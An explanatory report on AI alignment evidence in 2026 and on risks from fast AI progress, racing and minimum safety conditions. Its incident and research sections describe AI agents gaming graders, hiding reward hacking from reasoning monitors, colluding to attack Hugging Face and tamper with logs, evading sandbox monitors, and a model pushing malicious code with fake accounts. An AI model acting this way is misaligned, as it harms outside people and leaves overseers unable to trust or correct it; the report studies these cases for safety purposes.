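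The team also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it wants Claude to act) and stories about AI systems that behave well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that started out worse, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

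These results are evidence against the view that alignment training only ever teaches a model to pass tests. They also suggest a different cause of misbehaviour from the one in Cotra's story. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude 4's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats, did not fully cover its behaviour as an agent, so the model fell back on what it had learned from raw text, including science fiction about treacherous AI. In support of this, they found that Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

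If they are right, developers can close much of the gap with better data. But the reinforcement learning in these experiments rewarded harmless behaviour. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating, which is the situation Cotra had in mind.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values because they had earlier been trained on different documents about the values they were supposed to have. So Cotra was right that the same training can produce different aims. Developers also seem to have some influence over which aims a model ends up with.

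### Penalties and hidden cheating

Google unintentionally ran a partial test of Cotra's claim that penalising bad behaviour can teach a model to hide it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

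*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there were about 126 at the end, about 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start.

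This is roughly what Cotra predicted, on a small scale. The result doesn't show that the model was trying to deceive anyone, since gradient descent could produce the same figures just by making certain words less likely. The model still mentioned most of its hacks. But an overseer who relied on the model's reasoning would have thought hacking was becoming rarer, even though it was becoming more common.

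Other evidence suggests that cheating is more than a fixed habit. The experiments in *Why do models task game* varied what the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Pro believed about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points, and each of these beliefs affected whether it cheated. A model that takes account of how closely someone is checking has at least one skill that scheming would require, although it may use that skill only to get a better score.

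### Incidents in 2026

In May 2026 METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026). Some agents broke out of their test environments, and others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

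The most serious known incident began inside OpenAI. Since May, agents in training had been leaving one another messages on unauthorised boards, and on 26 June some agents gained full administrator access to an internal store of software. In July, agents attacked Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the July events for the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning.

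OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each was supposed to work alone and use one specified weakness in its target. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the exercises are impossible to solve that way. Agents with impossible exercises looked for ways to cheat and came across one another. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

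The agents' reasoning shows that they hoped data held by Hugging Face would reveal how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. At least a fifth of the agents in the transcripts were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their actions, and about 7% managed small alterations. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the scorer, not people. One agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

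Hundreds of agents knowingly broke the rules together, which is alarming, but their reasoning was about passing a test, and the investigators found no plan to gain power for its own sake. The investigators were not asked to establish whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances or how training had produced this behaviour. One researcher mentioned that the agents had received some training in collaboration, which may explain part of the behaviour. The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they could not rule out that it misled them, since it had taken part in the attack. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation while imposing very restrictive terms.

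Another incident took place in July at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI had given Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

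*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on bad grounds, that the people it was targeting were only part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. A developer who only asked the model about right and wrong would therefore have learned little about what it would do. As at OpenAI, though, the model seems to have been trying to finish the exercise. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less strongly.

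### Models that suspect a test

Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 more aggressive than any other model they tested, including newer ones, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models may have behaved better because they were better trained or because they were better at recognising tests, and the two organisations disagree about which it was. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state to look for cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. It found this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models.

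A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it suspects a test. If it suspects one in a share *s* of scenarios and misbehaves at rate *u* in the others, then the measured rate is

*r* = (1 − *s*) × *u*

Suppose a model misbehaves in 3% of test runs, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, it misbehaves in 5.3% of the runs where it suspects nothing. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, that figure rises to 75%. These are not estimates of how Mythos 5.2 behaves, because the 3% is invented and the assumption that the model never misbehaves when suspicious is extreme. But they show that a low measured rate can be weak evidence of good behavior when a model nearly always suspects a test.

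Suspicion can also make a model behave worse in tests than in ordinary use, because it may think nothing is real. Mythos 5, for example, treated the idea that its targets were simulated as a reason to go ahead. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how suspicion changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or even in which direction. Until someone measures this, the better behaviour of the newer models is encouraging but hard to interpret.

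Monitoring models as they work would avoid some of these problems, but it is also getting harder. AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed-off environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* that in the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

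This experiment measured what the models could do on request and gives little idea of how often they would try to escape unasked. AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. The previous best was about six minutes. If models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, future investigators may learn less from transcripts than Wijk and colleagues did.

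### Bounded misalignment

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, takes a more reassuring view of failures like these. His July essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) argues that current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that when a model fails at a task, the failure is still related to that task. The model may follow the letter of its instructions but ignore their purpose, or in its push to finish it may break rules any sensible person would respect. But it rarely pretends to do the task while secretly working towards something unrelated.

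If this is right, developers can use AI to monitor AI. If each monitor misses one offence in five and the monitors fail independently, three monitors will all miss the same offence only 0.8% of the time (0.2³ = 0.008). Adding monitors would not help if they shared a secret aim with the model they were watching. If misalignment is bounded, developers could also use their strongest models as monitors, whereas someone worried about scheming might trust only weaker ones.

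Barak doesn't think an inability to plan is the only reason models are harmless. He points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with reasoning that ran to 125 pages even in summary. Such a model can clearly carry out a long plan. He accepts that a good enough schemer would escape notice, and recommends monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming while they are still bad at it.

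The attack on Hugging Face fits Barak's description in one way, since everything the agents did was related to passing ExploitGym. It also shows that agents with bounded aims can commit serious crimes against outsiders. The agents colluded even though they had different exercises. But they were all trying to fool the same scorer, and a monitor with a different job would have had less reason to join them. The incident therefore weakens Barak's case for AI monitors but doesn't refute it.

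Another reply is that failures that do limited harm may lead to more harmful ones. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did only minor harm. Their rate of successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm then rose from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of cheating that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the effect is likely to be smaller in real work. Even so, a company that tolerates seemingly harmless cheating may be training its models to cheat when the harm would be serious.

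Barak himself expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI systems help to build their successors, because it would be a strange coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. The simplest version of his idea is that misalignment *m* changes in proportion to its current level:

d*m*/d*t* = *km*

Misalignment shrinks toward zero if *k* is negative and grows exponentially if *k* is positive. If each new model were 10% less misaligned than the last, about 12% of the original misalignment would remain after twenty models. If each were 10% more misaligned, misalignment would be almost seven times its original level. Barak is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries, but he says this remains to be seen.

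How long the risk stays low depends on what is keeping it low now. Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May that models were not yet capable enough for failures such as blackmail to pose catastrophic risks. They did not know whether their training methods would keep working as models improved. They also acknowledged that Anthropic's audits could not yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic on its own. The reassurance rests partly on models' limited abilities, so it will weaken as models improve.

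### Why none of these models shows the untreated default

All the models in these tests and incidents had received some safety work. Even the OpenAI research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was not, as far as Wijk and colleagues understood, a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to help with any request. AISI tested Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards against hacking, but the model still had Anthropic's alignment training.

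The closest example of a model built without safety work is probably the one that chose blackmail 65% of the time before it was trained on documents and stories. It had received only a small amount of general chat training, but those chats came from Anthropic's production training, which already reflected a good deal of safety work. The researchers had also designed the scenario to elicit blackmail, so we can't infer from the 65% rate how often such a model would act against people in an ordinary job.

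Without any safety work, models would probably misbehave more often than these did. They might also misbehave more openly, as Google's model did before the penalty trained it to leave things out, so developers might notice the problem sooner. To measure the default directly, a developer would have to train two versions of the same advanced model, one with the work it does only to prevent severe harm and one without, and compare their behavior in situations that neither identified as a possible test.

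## Why fast progress would make failure more likely

A comparison like that would soon be out of date, because much more capable models would replace the two it tested. Many people who worry about AI see this speed as a danger in itself. They claim that fast progress leaves developers less time to find and fix faults, that it makes faults harder to notice because AI systems do more of the research, and that it comes from a race between companies, which rewards those that cut corners. Each claim could be true without the others. For example, a company with no rivals could still automate its research faster than its staff could check the results.

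### Less time to find and fix faults

Suppose time horizons double every *d* months, and developers tested a safeguard *L* months ago. Today's models then have horizons

2^(*L*/*d*)

times as long as the models in that test. Kinniment and colleagues put the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, so for a safeguard tested a year ago the factor is 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, compared with about three at the older rate. Since only the ratio of *L* to *d* matters, halving the doubling time has the same effect as making all safety work take twice as long.

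The pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post that found a doubling time of 3.5 months, listed three possibilities: progress slows in 2026 or 2027, AI does very well on the benchmarks without becoming generally capable, or general human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s. The November figure suggests that the slowdown has not started.

A tenfold longer horizon weakens some safeguards more than others. A cap on how much money an agent can spend works about as well on a strong model as on a weak one. But reading a model's written reasoning works only for problems that the model can't solve without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra can do much more without writing than earlier models could, so a developer who relied on tests of those models would be overconfident in this safeguard.

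People and institutions also need time to react. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, ask readers to imagine the discoveries of the past century being made in ten years. The Manhattan Project would have started three months before the bombing of Hiroshima. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People wouldn't think or talk any faster, so it would be as if technology advanced at its usual rate while everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

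### The feedback loop in AI research

Progress could become much faster still if AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems. Better AI would do better research, which would produce better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a software feedback loop, because it could run without any new chips. The loop would speed up or fade out depending on how quickly improvements become harder to find.

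Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. If AI does all the research, and the amount it does rises in proportion to efficiency, then each doubling of efficiency takes

2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. If *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, and ten of them take less than four and a half years. If *r* is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer than the last, and ten take more than fifty years. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that estimates from various kinds of software generally put *r* above 1. They give roughly even odds that the loop would make AI progress accelerate, and they expect it to level off eventually.

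They also think AI is likely to bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade even without this loop. The world's human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year, because each year companies have 2.5 times as much computing power for running models, and running a model of a given quality costs about a tenth as much as the year before. This growth hardly affects the world's total research effort while AI does little of it. Once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows almost as fast as AI's contribution.

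In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing at that point and there is no feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. Much of this growth would be wasted, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. Allowing for both, they calculate that a century of progress in a decade would need about 600 times as much research effort by the end. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well. The growth in the conservative scenario is still a thousand times larger.

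That is a wide margin, but the calculation applies only once AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires. More thinking also wouldn't make patients respond to a drug sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that fields such as mathematics and computer science could supply enough progress even if medicine stood still, though not everyone would call that a century of progress. But computer science matters most for the risk of an AI takeover.

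### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. Their published report focuses on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

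Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

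METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that help from AI now accounts for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. One such factor could be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of AI capability had sped up, apparently because of these models. They came from a change in how companies train AI, which people could have made without much help from AI.

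METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. But it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't verify much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster.

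If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so the growth rates of the two add up. Let *g*_c be the growth rate of computing power and *g*_s the earlier growth rate of software efficiency. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, software progress has to speed up by a factor of

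*x* = 2 + *g*_c/*g*_s

for the total to double. Cotra puts *x* at roughly 2.5 to 3, and widens this to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain. Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to become *x*² times as productive, or about four to nine times. The easy ideas have also been running out faster since the acceleration began, so she thinks the speed-up may now need to be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about twelve times as productive.

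Cotra stresses that her figure is very uncertain. She notes that if the acceleration is self-reinforcing, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. That would require progress on benchmarks to carry over to all of AI research, which METR's assessment did not establish.

### Faults that are harder to notice

Cotra writes that a tenfold speed-up is as if Anthropic's researchers experienced ten days for every day that passed outside. The people who check their work don't read or think any faster. If output grows tenfold and the number of checkers stays the same, they can either give each piece of work a tenth as much attention or leave most of the checking to AI. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack already had to rely on one of the models involved to read most of their material.

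Some faults could also pass from one model to the next. For example, an AI might write the program that scores its successor's answers and leave a loophole in it. The successor may learn to use the loophole, and may then help write the next scoring program. This could happen without any system scheming, and with each step the staff would find it harder to trace the problem to its source.

Even the acceleration was hard to judge. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate of progress the company sustained before AI contributed much. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at that rate and AI is a plausible cause. In August 2026 Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic called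 it plausible that the factor already exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The error was small, since 1.97 is close to two, but a reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was further away than it was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous report for relying on a weak staff survey and for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

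On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one was only about that model.

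Outside specialists were surprised too. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). All these people were looking for acceleration, and nobody was trying to hide it from Anthropic's staff. A flaw that nobody was looking for, or that a model was concealing, would probably take longer to find.

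### Racing and cutting corners

A company that noticed a problem would still have to decide whether to slow down and fix it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of that decision. Each team in a race to build the first powerful AI has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

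Suppose the leading team has a capability of 0.5 and its only rival has 0.3. If the rival takes no precautions, it scores 0.3. The leader scores 0.5 − *s*, where *s* is its safety level, so it wins only if *s* is below 0.2. Even with *s* just under 0.2, a disaster is about 80% likely.

A rival that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster if it wins, so it would have to dislike the leader a great deal to race in this way. The model represents this dislike with a number *e*, called enmity. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can overtake it only by choosing a level just under *s* − 0.2, and that is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only when

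*s* − 0.2 > *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* > 0.2/*e*

When *e* is 1, the rival thinks the leader's success is as bad as a disaster, and the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2. When *e* is 0.5, the leader can choose a level of up to 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 60%.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance determines each team's capability. If capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

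| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more knowledge of their positions in the race. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while teams that don't know their positions have less to gain from doing so.

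These high figures depend on how much a team can gain by skimping on safety. In the examples above, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 10 instead, differences in capability would usually decide the race. With two teams, full knowledge and enmity of 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to about 10%.

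The model also assumes that there is only one race, that the teams can't make agreements, and that only the winner gains anything from building a capable AI. In practice, AI companies release new models every few months and can learn from one another's accidents, and their customers pay for some kinds of safety. However, a strong feedback loop would make the assumption of a single decisive race more realistic, since a small lead could grow into a very large one. The model's explanation of why competitors might neglect safety doesn't depend on how fast AI improves, so it applies to slow races too.

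At least one company describes its position in similar terms. Anthropic had to publish an account of its business and the risks it faces before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes this document to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless AI largely takes over the work of improving AI, and that it would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

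### Reasons to worry less about speed

AI may improve much faster than it changes the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. For instance, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find better ways to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor argued for a version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

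MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that institutions change slowly, but this worries them. Which side is right depends on whether institutions must adopt AI before it can do great harm. If the danger comes from AI running hospitals and banks, slow adoption gives people time to discover its faults. Slow adoption protects much less against an AI still inside the company that made it, as most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were.

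Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI research will speed up as much as the feedback loop suggests. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is compatible with METR's doubling, which applies only to well-specified tasks. The loop might speed up research until a shortage of good judgement about what to try next limited it.

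The researcher Ege Erdil also expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. A date that late would leave far more time to prepare, but a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion within about two years is still high.

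Faster AI could also speed up safety research. Suppose AI makes most safety work ten times faster, but a share *f* of it takes as long as before, such as talks with governments or watching how a model behaves over months of use. Safety work as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/10)

Safety work keeps up with a doubling in the pace of AI progress only if *f* is below about 44%. It speeds up by a factor of 2.7 if *f* is 30%, but only 1.8 if *f* is 50%. Cotra estimated that capability research needed a tenfold gain in labour to double the pace of progress. Safety work that needs few large experiments might do better, but much of it is open-ended, and AI seems to help least with open-ended work.

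The balance also depends on how much computing power companies give to safety. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety and capabilities, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic stopped the check before METR reached a conclusion.

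## What makes a condition a minimum requirement

If safety work may not keep up with AI progress, the people doing it need to know which parts are essential and what it means to call a part essential.

A condition is necessary for a result if the result never happens without it, and sufficient if the result always happens with it. Several conditions are jointly sufficient if together they guarantee the result. A fire needs fuel, oxygen and heat, so each of these is necessary for a fire. Either cooling the fire with water or smothering it with a blanket is sufficient to put it out, so neither method is necessary. But putting it out does require removing at least one of fuel, oxygen or heat.

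Few claims about AI can be this definite, because even a careless company might be lucky. A minimum requirement is therefore a condition without which, under stated assumptions, the chance of catastrophe stays unacceptably high. If *A* stands for the assumptions and *R* for the highest acceptable risk, a condition *C* is a minimum requirement when

P(catastrophe | *A*, best plan without *C*) > *R*

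To show that a measure is a minimum requirement, one has to show that no available plan without it would be safe enough, not just that it reduces risk. Whether this is true can change with *R* and with *A*, which includes who will cooperate and how hard alignment is.

### Hobbhahn's two conditions

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for scheming, imagined an AI company that expected to build AI as good as a top human researcher by 2027. The company would follow his advice but accept a delay of no more than three months. He named two things it would need "at a minimum or the default scenario is catastrophic".

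One minimum requirement is that the model weights and the company's other technical secrets are secure by the time AI can replace a top researcher. Otherwise someone could steal the model, or the model could copy itself to computers outside the company. Nobody could then be sure that the copy was running under the company's safeguards.

The other condition is that the first AI to speed up alignment research greatly, perhaps tenfold, is not successfully scheming. This condition is met if the AI has no hidden aims, if its overseers detect any it has, or if they prevent it from acting on them. Hobbhahn hoped that such an AI could do a century of human safety research in less than a year, and that the company would use the results to make the next AI safe.

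His assumptions were deliberately pessimistic: nobody is willing to stop racing, researchers make no major breakthrough in aligning AI or understanding how it works, governments agree on no major treaty, and the United States and Britain pass no major new laws. He also assumed that developers go on training AI in much the same way, although its written reasoning may become unreadable.

He was more hopeful about other things. He assumed there would be only a few leading projects, almost certainly American and protected by the government. He also wanted the companies' leaders to be trustworthy enough to use the AI for safety research, and he wanted no war or foreign sabotage to interrupt that research. He left these out of his list to keep it short, but they show that his two conditions are not enough, even together. A company could have secure weights and an honest AI and still use that AI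 only to build a stronger one sooner.

The kind of AI he had in mind may be close. Cotra estimated a roughly tenfold productivity gain at Anthropic, which is similar to his figure, but her estimate was for capabilities research, and alignment research may have sped up less.

### Taking one condition away

We can test whether a condition is required by removing it and looking for something that could replace it. Without secure weights, for example, a rival government could steal the model and run it without safeguards, in which case the original company's precautions may achieve little. An agreement committing both governments to the same safeguards could limit the damage, but Hobbhahn assumed there would be no treaty.

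*What's the short timeline plan?* calls for at least the fourth of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, but its readers disagreed about how much security the plan needs. Shah thought things might still go well with less, even if only by luck. Another commenter thought level four was too low for any plan that relies on an American lead, because the most capable states could still steal the weights if they made it a top priority. A third asked what would happen if openly available models needed only some further training to become dangerous. In that case, securing the best model would protect people much less. Security therefore matters most when few developers are near the frontier and the safest of them is well ahead.

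If the weights are secure but the AI is scheming and nobody can detect or stop it, the company could leave alignment research to people. This would be a serious option if they had much longer than three months. One reader suggested a rule against building vastly superhuman AI, which governments and companies would enforce while researchers used weaker systems. Another, Akash, pointed out that Hobbhahn's plan assumes governments won't react in time. A plan that relied on governments would involve showing officials what dangerous AI can do, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what the other companies should do if one got far ahead. Hobbhahn's condition about scheming is close to necessary while the race continues, but much less so if people can stop the race.

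Hobbhahn also listed measures for meeting his two conditions, and wrote that the most important group seemed "absolutely required". This group includes monitoring the AI's written reasoning and a second line of defence called control, which means safeguards designed to work even if the AI is scheming. Shah objected that catastrophe would not become very likely if a company kept the reasoning readable and monitored it but had no second line of defence. He found it hard to see how anyone could think otherwise and still believe the full plan would work.

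For example, suppose the full plan leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe and dropping control raises it to 90%. Control would then have to prevent about 94% of the catastrophes that every other measure had missed, which is a lot to expect from a backup. Hobbhahn accepted the objection but replied that a plan without these measures would clearly carry more risk than he or humanity should take, and that this limit was far below certain catastrophe.

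His new claim is easier to defend, but it depends on the limit. Suppose the AI would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time if nobody took precautions, and that monitoring and control would each prevent 80% of these catastrophes, independently of each other. Either measure alone leaves a risk of 8%, and the two together leave 1.6%.

| Highest acceptable risk | What the company needs |
|---|---|
| 50% | Neither measure |
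| 10% | Monitoring or control |
| 5% | Monitoring and control |
| 1% | Monitoring, control and something else |

The AI is equally dangerous in every row, so two people who agree about the technology could still disagree about whether control is a minimum requirement. Hobbhahn gave no figure for his limit, though he wrote that a better plan would state how much risk the developer was willing to take.

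### Four ways to survive

Hobbhahn assumed a race that nobody would stop. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a wider range of futures. They analyse an argument with two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they describe four ways this could happen, which they call survival stories.

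In one story, technical barriers prevent AI from ever becoming powerful enough. The authors doubt this, partly because AI could help improve AI. They add that disaster may not require superintelligence, since millions of AI systems of roughly human ability could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and controlled many weapons. Some critics argue that today's methods can't produce long-term planning, or that training data will run out. The authors reply that such obstacles might delay powerful AI for decades but probably not for thousands of years.

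In another scenario, humanity bans the research. Countries would have to agree that the danger was serious, give up large benefits and trust one another not to cheat. An accident might persuade them, but a small one may not be enough, and a very large one is less likely. People also tolerate a great deal of harm from useful technology. Air pollution kills about seven million people a year, and governments have not banned most of the machines that cause it.

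In the remaining two stories, AI becomes extremely powerful. In one, its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity. It need not love people, and might be more interested in mathematics or in leaving for space. The paper notes that this may not last, because if the first such AI flew away, companies would try to build another that stayed and was useful. In the other, people can reliably detect and disable any AI that wants to destroy them.

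Humanity needs at least one of these to happen, but any one would be enough, so no single one is strictly necessary. The paper's definition of destruction includes the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, but not a world where AI holds political power and leaves people free in their private lives. That world could still be an existential catastrophe in this report's sense if the loss of control permanently ruined humanity's prospects.

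Cappelen and colleagues calculate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. They illustrate this with several imaginary people. The table shows the probability each person gives to each story, assuming the ones above it fail.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Ban fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
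| Technical barriers | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Ban | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Harmless aims | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Detecting and disabling | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | **0.01%** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **47.9%** | **65.6%** |

The strong optimist gives each survival story a 90% chance, and the pessimist gives each a 10% chance. Because destruction requires all four stories to fail, the pessimist's estimate of the risk is 6,561 times as high. The paper argues that the strong optimist is too confident and that the risk is at least 5%. To keep the total risk from exceeding 5%, even someone who gives an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful must give at least a 75% chance that people survive if it does.

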